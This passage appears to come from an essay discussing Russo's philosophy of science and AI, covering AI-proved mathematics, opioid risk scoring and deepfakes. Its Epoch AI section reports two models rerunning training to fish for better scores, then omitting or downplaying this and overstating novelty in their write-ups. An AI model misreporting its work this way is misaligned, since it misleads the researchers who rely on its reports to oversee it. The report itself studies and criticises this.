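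A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how the system divides the work. A coordinating program splits the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents pursue them in parallel. Some reviewing agents then check the drafts one at a time, while others compare them side by side to catch shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until an agent has shown it is right. The coordinator may not guess at answers or favour a line of attack. These rules are a clear example of Russo's second step, since people decided how much freedom each part of the system would have.

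Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind, guided the work. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, notes that Pagano took his doctorate under Lenstra, and that Thang Luong led the DeepMind programme. Pagano understood the main idea only after the agents had a complete proof. He then turned it into a method for every odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and further results about class groups.

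As part of the checking, the agents rewrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer verify every logical step, and the proofs passed. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the same as the theorem in the paper. Johan Commelin of the Mathlib Initiative said in Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that human experts have to read the code to establish this. He was talking about a large set of proofs that OpenAI had released in October, some of which appeared to formalise weaker statements than the papers made. In the Cohen–Lenstra case, only people at DeepMind can read the code until the company posts the Lean files.

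Pagano and DeepMind answer for the result. Pagano can answer for it because he knows what the theorem means, has a mechanical check of the proof and now understands why the proof works. The agents have no standing to correct or withdraw a paper. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers it had released when a misplaced minus sign turned up in them.

For a time the agents had a proof that Pagano did not yet understand, a situation Humphreys would have recognized. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Crooked Timber quotes, compares AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at your destination, so you miss the benefits of the journey. But Pagano made part of the journey afterwards, and what he learned gave the agents more to do. Both sides gained, which counts against the zero-sum view.

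The case fits less well with Russo's idea of refusing a gap that is too wide. If Pagano had applied it strictly when he could not yet follow the proof, he would have rejected a correct result. A more workable rule is that people must be able to check a result before they rely on it, even if they cannot yet follow how the machine reached it.

Russo also asks that people be able to say which agents share the knowledge in a given case. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), another number theory paper, has a section that identifies them. The paper builds on a manuscript that an internal OpenAI model produced. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out an explicit version of the argument, wrote the code for the new formal proof and drafted most of the text. The human author posed the problem, decided to rely on a formal proof instead of the OpenAI manuscript, and chose which axioms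 to allow and which checks to make. The section also lists what a reader can accept without trusting the AI, starting with two theorems that two separate programs have checked.

OpenAI's October release of 722 papers at once shows why Kera's question matters. Some mathematicians saw major advances in the papers, but others resented having to check them. One topologist told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians had to either check it all or concede that the conjectures were proved, and that they lacked the resources to correct the record. These mathematicians had no say in how much autonomy the machines got or how many papers OpenAI released.

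### Research without a mechanical check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the evaluations in which agents have done well use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. The research group Epoch AI ran an experiment in which success was not easy to verify.

Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of processing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen that method. On a generous assessment, Sol's method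 achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after an adjustment for its much slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Suppose a method does nothing and scores vary randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, and anyone who reports only that run will seem to have found an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol left its reruns out. Both models also made their methods sound newer than they were.

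Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They tested the models against only one human method, so the experiment cannot show how common the problem is. It is the same problem as the 25 spurious markers in the exposome example, except that here the models chose which runs to keep.

Lean rejects a false step no matter who wrote it, but a research write-up can mislead without containing a false sentence. Owen and Bye say that these write-ups misled mostly by omission. The transcripts showed that both models had recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. A reader with only the write-ups would have been much less likely to find this out. For research of this kind, Russo's "dialogue" has to include access to the record of what the machine did and someone with the time to read it.

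Epoch AI's researchers answer for what they published. If they had passed along Sol's write-up unchanged, the mistake would have been theirs, because they set the task and had the transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models, and they answer for releasing models that overstate their results. Russo's second step treats both groups simply as "people", but they have different things to answer for when a laboratory works with a model that another company built.

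## How the book was received and extended to AI design and generative AI

*Techno-Scientific Practices* came out with praise from three of Russo's colleagues. In her *Preface to Federica Russo's monograph Techno-Scientific Practices*, Mieke Boon predicts that historians will see the book as groundbreaking because it created a tradition of cooperation between philosophers of science in practice, philosophers of technology and researchers in science and technology studies. She calls connecting these fields a "tour de force" because their concepts, questions and methods differ. In their endorsements, Wybo Houkes of Eindhoven University of Technology calls Russo a "masterful bridge-builder", and Emma Tobin of University College London recommends the book to scholars in all three fields.

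The preface and endorsements were written to recommend the book, and Russo herself has an affiliation at University College London, so none of this counts as independent review. A search for reviews in academic journals found none. The endorsements also don't assess the book's most disputed claim, that instruments can be epistemic agents. Houkes repeats the phrase "human and artificial epistemic agents" without saying whether instruments are such agents. Alvarado went further, citing the book to support the idea that machines may be epistemic agents.

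### Why an inspectable system is not enough

Philosophers have responded in more detail to a paper on AI that Russo wrote with two colleagues in Amsterdam. *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans, 2022) starts from a common proposal to make AI fair by turning the opaque box into a glass box that people can inspect. They posted this draft six months before the book appeared, so it is more a parallel project than a sequel. The final version (2024) first went online in 2023.

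They object that transparency and explainability are technical matters, or topics for philosophers of science, and that working on them leaves the ethics of AI largely disconnected from its epistemology. The drug monitoring programs that Pozzi and Durán (2024) describe in *From ethics to epistemology and back again* illustrate the problem. These programs, used in the United States, rely on algorithms to predict which patients will misuse opioids. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients misuse them, and that a program flags 90 percent of those who do and 10 percent of those who don't. It will flag 18 misusers (20 × 0.9) and 98 other patients (980 × 0.1), so about five in six of the flagged patients don't misuse opioids. Making the program fully transparent wouldn't change whom it flags. Inspecting it can reveal these numbers, but somebody still has to decide whether catching 18 misusers justifies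 refusing pain relief to 98 others.

Russo and her co-authors therefore want people to consider values explicitly at every stage: design, implementation, use and assessment. In the opioid case, designers decide what counts as misuse and how many false alarms to accept. The authority that implements the program decides whether a high score warns the doctor or blocks the prescription. The doctor who uses it decides how much weight to give the score against the patient's account. Whoever assesses the program decides whose complaints matter and whether to check error rates for narrower groups, such as poor patients with disabilities. The error rate for that group could be high even if the rates for all poor patients and for all disabled patients look acceptable.

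They call this approach "epistemology-cum-ethics" to signal that epistemology and ethics are equally important. They develop it from the designers' point of view because they want designers to build values in from the start, and in the draft they present it as a complement to ethical reviews that come afterwards. A drawback of this focus is that designers also create the conditions under which other people can inspect their work, and a company with something to hide has little reason to create good conditions unless somebody forces it to.

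### Experts and non-experts

The final version shifts the focus in two ways. People should ask whether they can trust the process that leads to an output, not just look at the output, and non-experts should be able to join experts in the assessment.

For the first change, the draft builds on computational reliabilism, a theory by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek. According to the theory, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) explain it in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a person can be justified in believing the results of an opaque system if the system is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. Evidence of reliability comes from verification and validation methods, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Most of this evidence is available without examining the system's inner workings.

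The draft adds the philosopher Kathleen Creel's account of transparency. She distinguishes knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. A hospital could know the first two and still not know that a patient got a high score because a clerk had entered a prescription twice.

Argumentation theory is relevant because people who cannot check something themselves usually rely on experts. An argument from expert opinion has the form "an expert in the field says that *p*, so *p* is probably true." Its strength depends on whether the expert works in the relevant field, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what the evidence is. Russo and colleagues use work on questions like these to show how people can critically test the design of an AI system. "This patient is a risk, because the program says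 so" has the form of an appeal to authority, but the program cannot answer these questions, so they have to go to the people who designed and tested it.

Different people can answer different questions. Suppose the program raises a patient's score when several doctors have prescribed opioids for her.

- A developer can find out how the program performed in tests and how much the number of doctors affects the score. The developer may not know that a cancer patient can easily have several prescribers.
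- The patient's physician knows this and would discount the score, but only if somebody has disclosed that the program counts prescribers.
- The patient may know nothing about algorithms or pharmacology. She does know that one of the prescriptions in her record belongs to a woman with the same name.

Each of them is an expert on something and a layperson about the rest. This is a better argument for including non-experts than a general appeal to democracy, because they can identify errors that the developers would miss. But not everyone's judgment is equally good on every question. If the patient suspects that the program is biased against people like her, someone still has to compare the error rates.

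Schmidt and Blatt's criticism of computational reliabilism bears on this, though they are not responding to Russo. They argue that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person comes to believe something, and so depends on the person. Their example is a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

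They also doubt that laypeople can easily pick out trustworthy experts. They propose certification by institutions that follow recognized standards and that other experts scrutinize. Developers would give these institutions a list of the main design choices and the problems they foresee. This would help the physician, who has no time to question developers about every score. But a certifier would probably not hear about the woman with the same name, so the patient still needs a way to contest her own result.

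The Cohen–Lenstra proof is an exception to the advice to judge the process. Once a proof like that has passed its checks, how the agents found it matters little. An opioid score has no such check, because the doctor acts on the prediction before anyone learns whether it was correct.

### Does ethics depend on epistemology?

Pozzi and Durán also want to join the two fields but think that Russo and her co-authors work at too general a level. They prefer to examine one setting, in which a system displaces physicians from their position of authority. In the opioid programs, physicians cannot see how the algorithm classifies patients, and the factors behind the score do not necessarily indicate misuse. Physicians are still expected to act on the score, and some patients have lost their medication or their doctor as a result.

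Pozzi and Durán also explain why the two fields remain separate, using as their example an influential survey of the ethics of algorithms by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues. The survey lists three epistemic concerns (inconclusive, inscrutable and misguided evidence), two normative ones (unfair outcomes and transformative effects), and traceability, which belongs to both groups. Pozzi and Durán argue that in such work epistemology merely informs ethics, so weak evidence can create a moral problem but moral considerations never change what counts as good evidence. This one-way approach also leaves out a wrong they call epistemic objectification, which means treating a patient as a source of data rather than as someone who knows about her own condition.

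Pozzi and Durán disagree with Russo and her co-authors mainly about the word "normative". The Amsterdam paper lists explainability as an epistemic matter and fairness as a normative one. Pozzi and Durán reply that epistemology is already normative, since it concerns what a physician *should* believe, and that the answer depends partly on what is at stake for the patient. If believing the score means leaving someone in severe pain, the physician should demand more evidence first.

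The reply is right about the physician, but the two papers are closer than they look. The 2022 draft draws on the literature on inductive risk, the problem discussed earlier with the threshold for a cancer marker, and that literature makes the same point. The papers disagree mostly about whether the distinction between epistemic and normative aspects obscures that point.

Dina Babushkina, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, reads epistemology-cum-ethics as an applied framework for designing and auditing systems. She wants a more theoretical account, "ethics-through-epistemology", in which the moral norms for using AI depend on the epistemic norms for its outputs. In her example, a program estimates how likely it is that an animal you cannot see is a dog, and you have to decide whether to take it home to your family. The program has a high reported success rate, but nobody has told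 you that every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow and that it uses the snow to recognize wolves. It could therefore easily mistake a wolf photographed on grass for a dog.

Babushkina uses the case to move the discussion of responsibility from blame after an action to the decision before it. Deciding responsibly requires asking what reasons there are to believe the output. She adds that AI users, unlike someone with a gun to their head, remain free and can usually look for more information, so they may be to blame if they let their own judgment decay. Her argument adds the responsibility of users to Russo's argument from design, which put most of the responsibility on the people who make the systems.

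The snow example supports Babushkina's order of dependence, because good intentions are of little use to someone who does not know what the program responds to. The opioid score example supports the reverse order, because nobody can decide how reliable the score must be without considering the harm a mistake would do. Both examples are convincing, so Russo and her co-authors have reason to treat ethics and epistemology as equally important, but this does not explain how to proceed when the two conflict.

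So far these responses come from a small circle. Pozzi and Durán work at Delft and Babushkina at Twente, two universities in the same Dutch federation. Durán co-wrote the theory that the Amsterdam draft builds on, and Russo was an independent member of Pozzi's doctoral committee. A call for papers for a September 2025 workshop, 4TU.Ethics' *Ethics and epistemology of AI at TU Delft (Mondai)*, cites the Amsterdam paper and the one by Pozzi and Durán as existing efforts to bring the two fields together, but Pozzi and Durán were among the organizers. These ties don't weaken the arguments, but they make the responses poor evidence of how far the arguments have spread.

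### From "interacting through" to "interacting with"

Bisconti and colleagues apply Russo's idea of poiêsis to generative AI. They start from the difference between interacting *through* a telephone, which connects the user to another person, and interacting *with* a chatbot, which produces the replies itself. They describe such a program as a "quasi-other", Don Ihde's term for something that people treat as neither a mere object nor another person. A user can know that a chatbot has no intentions and still have a conversation with it. A medical decision support system does not come across as a quasi-other, so the opioid score falls outside their account.

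Sociologists and philosophers use the term "socio-technical system" for people and technologies that shape one another. Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo call such a system "synthetic" when it includes generative AI as a participant.

They begin their description of these systems with actor-network theory, which they take from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In this theory, an actor is anything that can make a difference in a network, whether a person, a machine or an institution, and the actors are not ranked in advance. With a fabricated video of a politician, for example, the developer's motives affect what the program can do, and a user chooses the prompt and writes a title. A platform's software then determines who sees the video, and comments from friends affect whether a viewer believes it. A law could intervene at each of these points.

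The list is useful because it keeps anyone from blaming only the technology or only gullible viewers. Bisconti and colleagues object that the theory identifies who interacts with whom but does not explain how, so a policymaker can observe an outcome without knowing what caused it. They also object that the theory puts everything on one level, which makes a generative model hard to tell apart from other actors, including people.

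Poietic agency is meant to fill this gap. A recommendation algorithm can change how many people a message reaches, which may have large social effects, but it barely changes the content. A generative model produces new content, which can change what people believe about each other. The concept of poietic agency captures this difference, which actor-network theory does not mark. It does not yet explain why one viewer believes the video and another laughs at it, which was part of the first complaint.

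They also argue that AI does more than add contributors, because neural networks are imperfect. Their outputs can depart unexpectedly from the human material they imitate, and models trained on the output of other models may depart further. These flaws are a weak basis for a difference in kind, since developers work hard to remove them. The point about "interacting with" is stronger because it would also hold for a flawless chatbot.

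### Meaning without understanding

Bisconti and colleagues say that generative AI makes semantic artefacts but does not understand them, because it works by formal relations and probabilities. They give little argument for the claim about understanding. Their case mostly depends on the claim that AI makes semantic artefacts, which is about what happens to a text once it exists. Suppose a chatbot writes a summary of research on air pollution, and a teacher repeats a claim from it in class. The claim now circulates among people just as it would if a journalist had written the summary. The chatbot has added to the whole stock of signs and stories that a culture draws on, which Bisconti and colleagues call the "semiosphere", a term they borrow from the semiotician Juri Lotman.

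Bisconti and colleagues hold that analogue devices help to produce knowledge without making meaning. A critic could object that a thermometer's reading, like a chatbot's sentence, is a meaningful statement that no person wrote. They could make this distinction clearer by asking who fixed the meaning. The thermometer's makers decided in advance what each length of the column would mean, but nobody at the company that trained the chatbot decided what its sentence about air pollution would say.

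Producing knowledge requires much more than making something meaningful. The summary could be false, and the fabricated video is false. Bisconti and colleagues write that AI adds to "our collective knowledge", but to support this they need further checks that distinguish claims people have reason to believe from claims people only repeat.

### Deepfakes and the SOLARIS project

The paper came out of SOLARIS, an EU-funded project on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, videos and recordings made to pass for real ones. Russo described the project's plans in her 2023 talk for the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics, two months after it began. The researchers wanted to find out what makes people trust a deepfake, how deepfakes spread and threaten democratic processes, which interventions would limit the damage, and whether deepfakes have good uses. When they wrote the proposal, they were thinking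 mainly of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another tries to detect them. By the time the project started, about a year later, many other techniques existed and anyone could make a deepfake in minutes.

The project planned to study several influences on trust together. Some are features of the video, such as whether a label discloses that it is fake, how it represents its target, and whether its maker inserted false material into a genuine recording. Others are features of the situation in which people see it. Russo's example was that a deepfake may affect people differently when a social network recommends it than when a relative sends it on WhatsApp.

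The theory needs evidence from experiments. Researchers could show the same fake video to two similar groups, one through a recommendation and the other through a message from a relative, and compare how many people in each group believe it. If the numbers differed, the cause would be the relation between sender and viewer, since the video was the same. The 2024 paper is purely theoretical and reports no such experiments.

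### Equal producers, unequal responsibility

Bisconti and colleagues write that the concept of a poietic agent "does not prioritise human agents in the production of knowledge". Russo has also argued that people, as designers, are responsible for what they and their machines produce together. These claims seem to conflict, because the first gives people no priority over machines, while the second gives them a special responsibility.

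They are compatible if they answer different questions. A search dog may contribute more than its handler to finding a lost child, but if the dog bites someone, the handler is responsible. The method of levels of abstraction, which Russo takes from Floridi, allows the same separation. To find out who contributed to a text, an analyst needs observables such as which parts the program wrote and which the user changed. To find out who is responsible for harm, the analyst needs different observables, namely who could foresee the harm, who could have prevented it, and who can now correct it. A program may contribute much of a text without being responsible for the harm the text causes.

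The 2024 paper allows for this by extending Russo's point, that people are always in the loop, to automated stock trading. Trading programs respond to other programs, but people have built them and can set rules for them.

The paper's point about unpredictability is harder to reconcile with Russo's account. Her argument from design depends on people deciding how much autonomy machines get, but Bisconti and colleagues stress that nobody can fully predict what generative AI will produce. A developer who could not foresee a particular false sentence is not responsible for it in the way that a person who wrote it would be. But the developer released the model knowing that it sometimes produces false sentences, just as the handler knew that dogs bite. People in that position are responsible for the risk they chose to take and for what they did to limit it. A person who requests and posts a deepfake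 also intends the deception, so the model's unpredictability does not excuse them.
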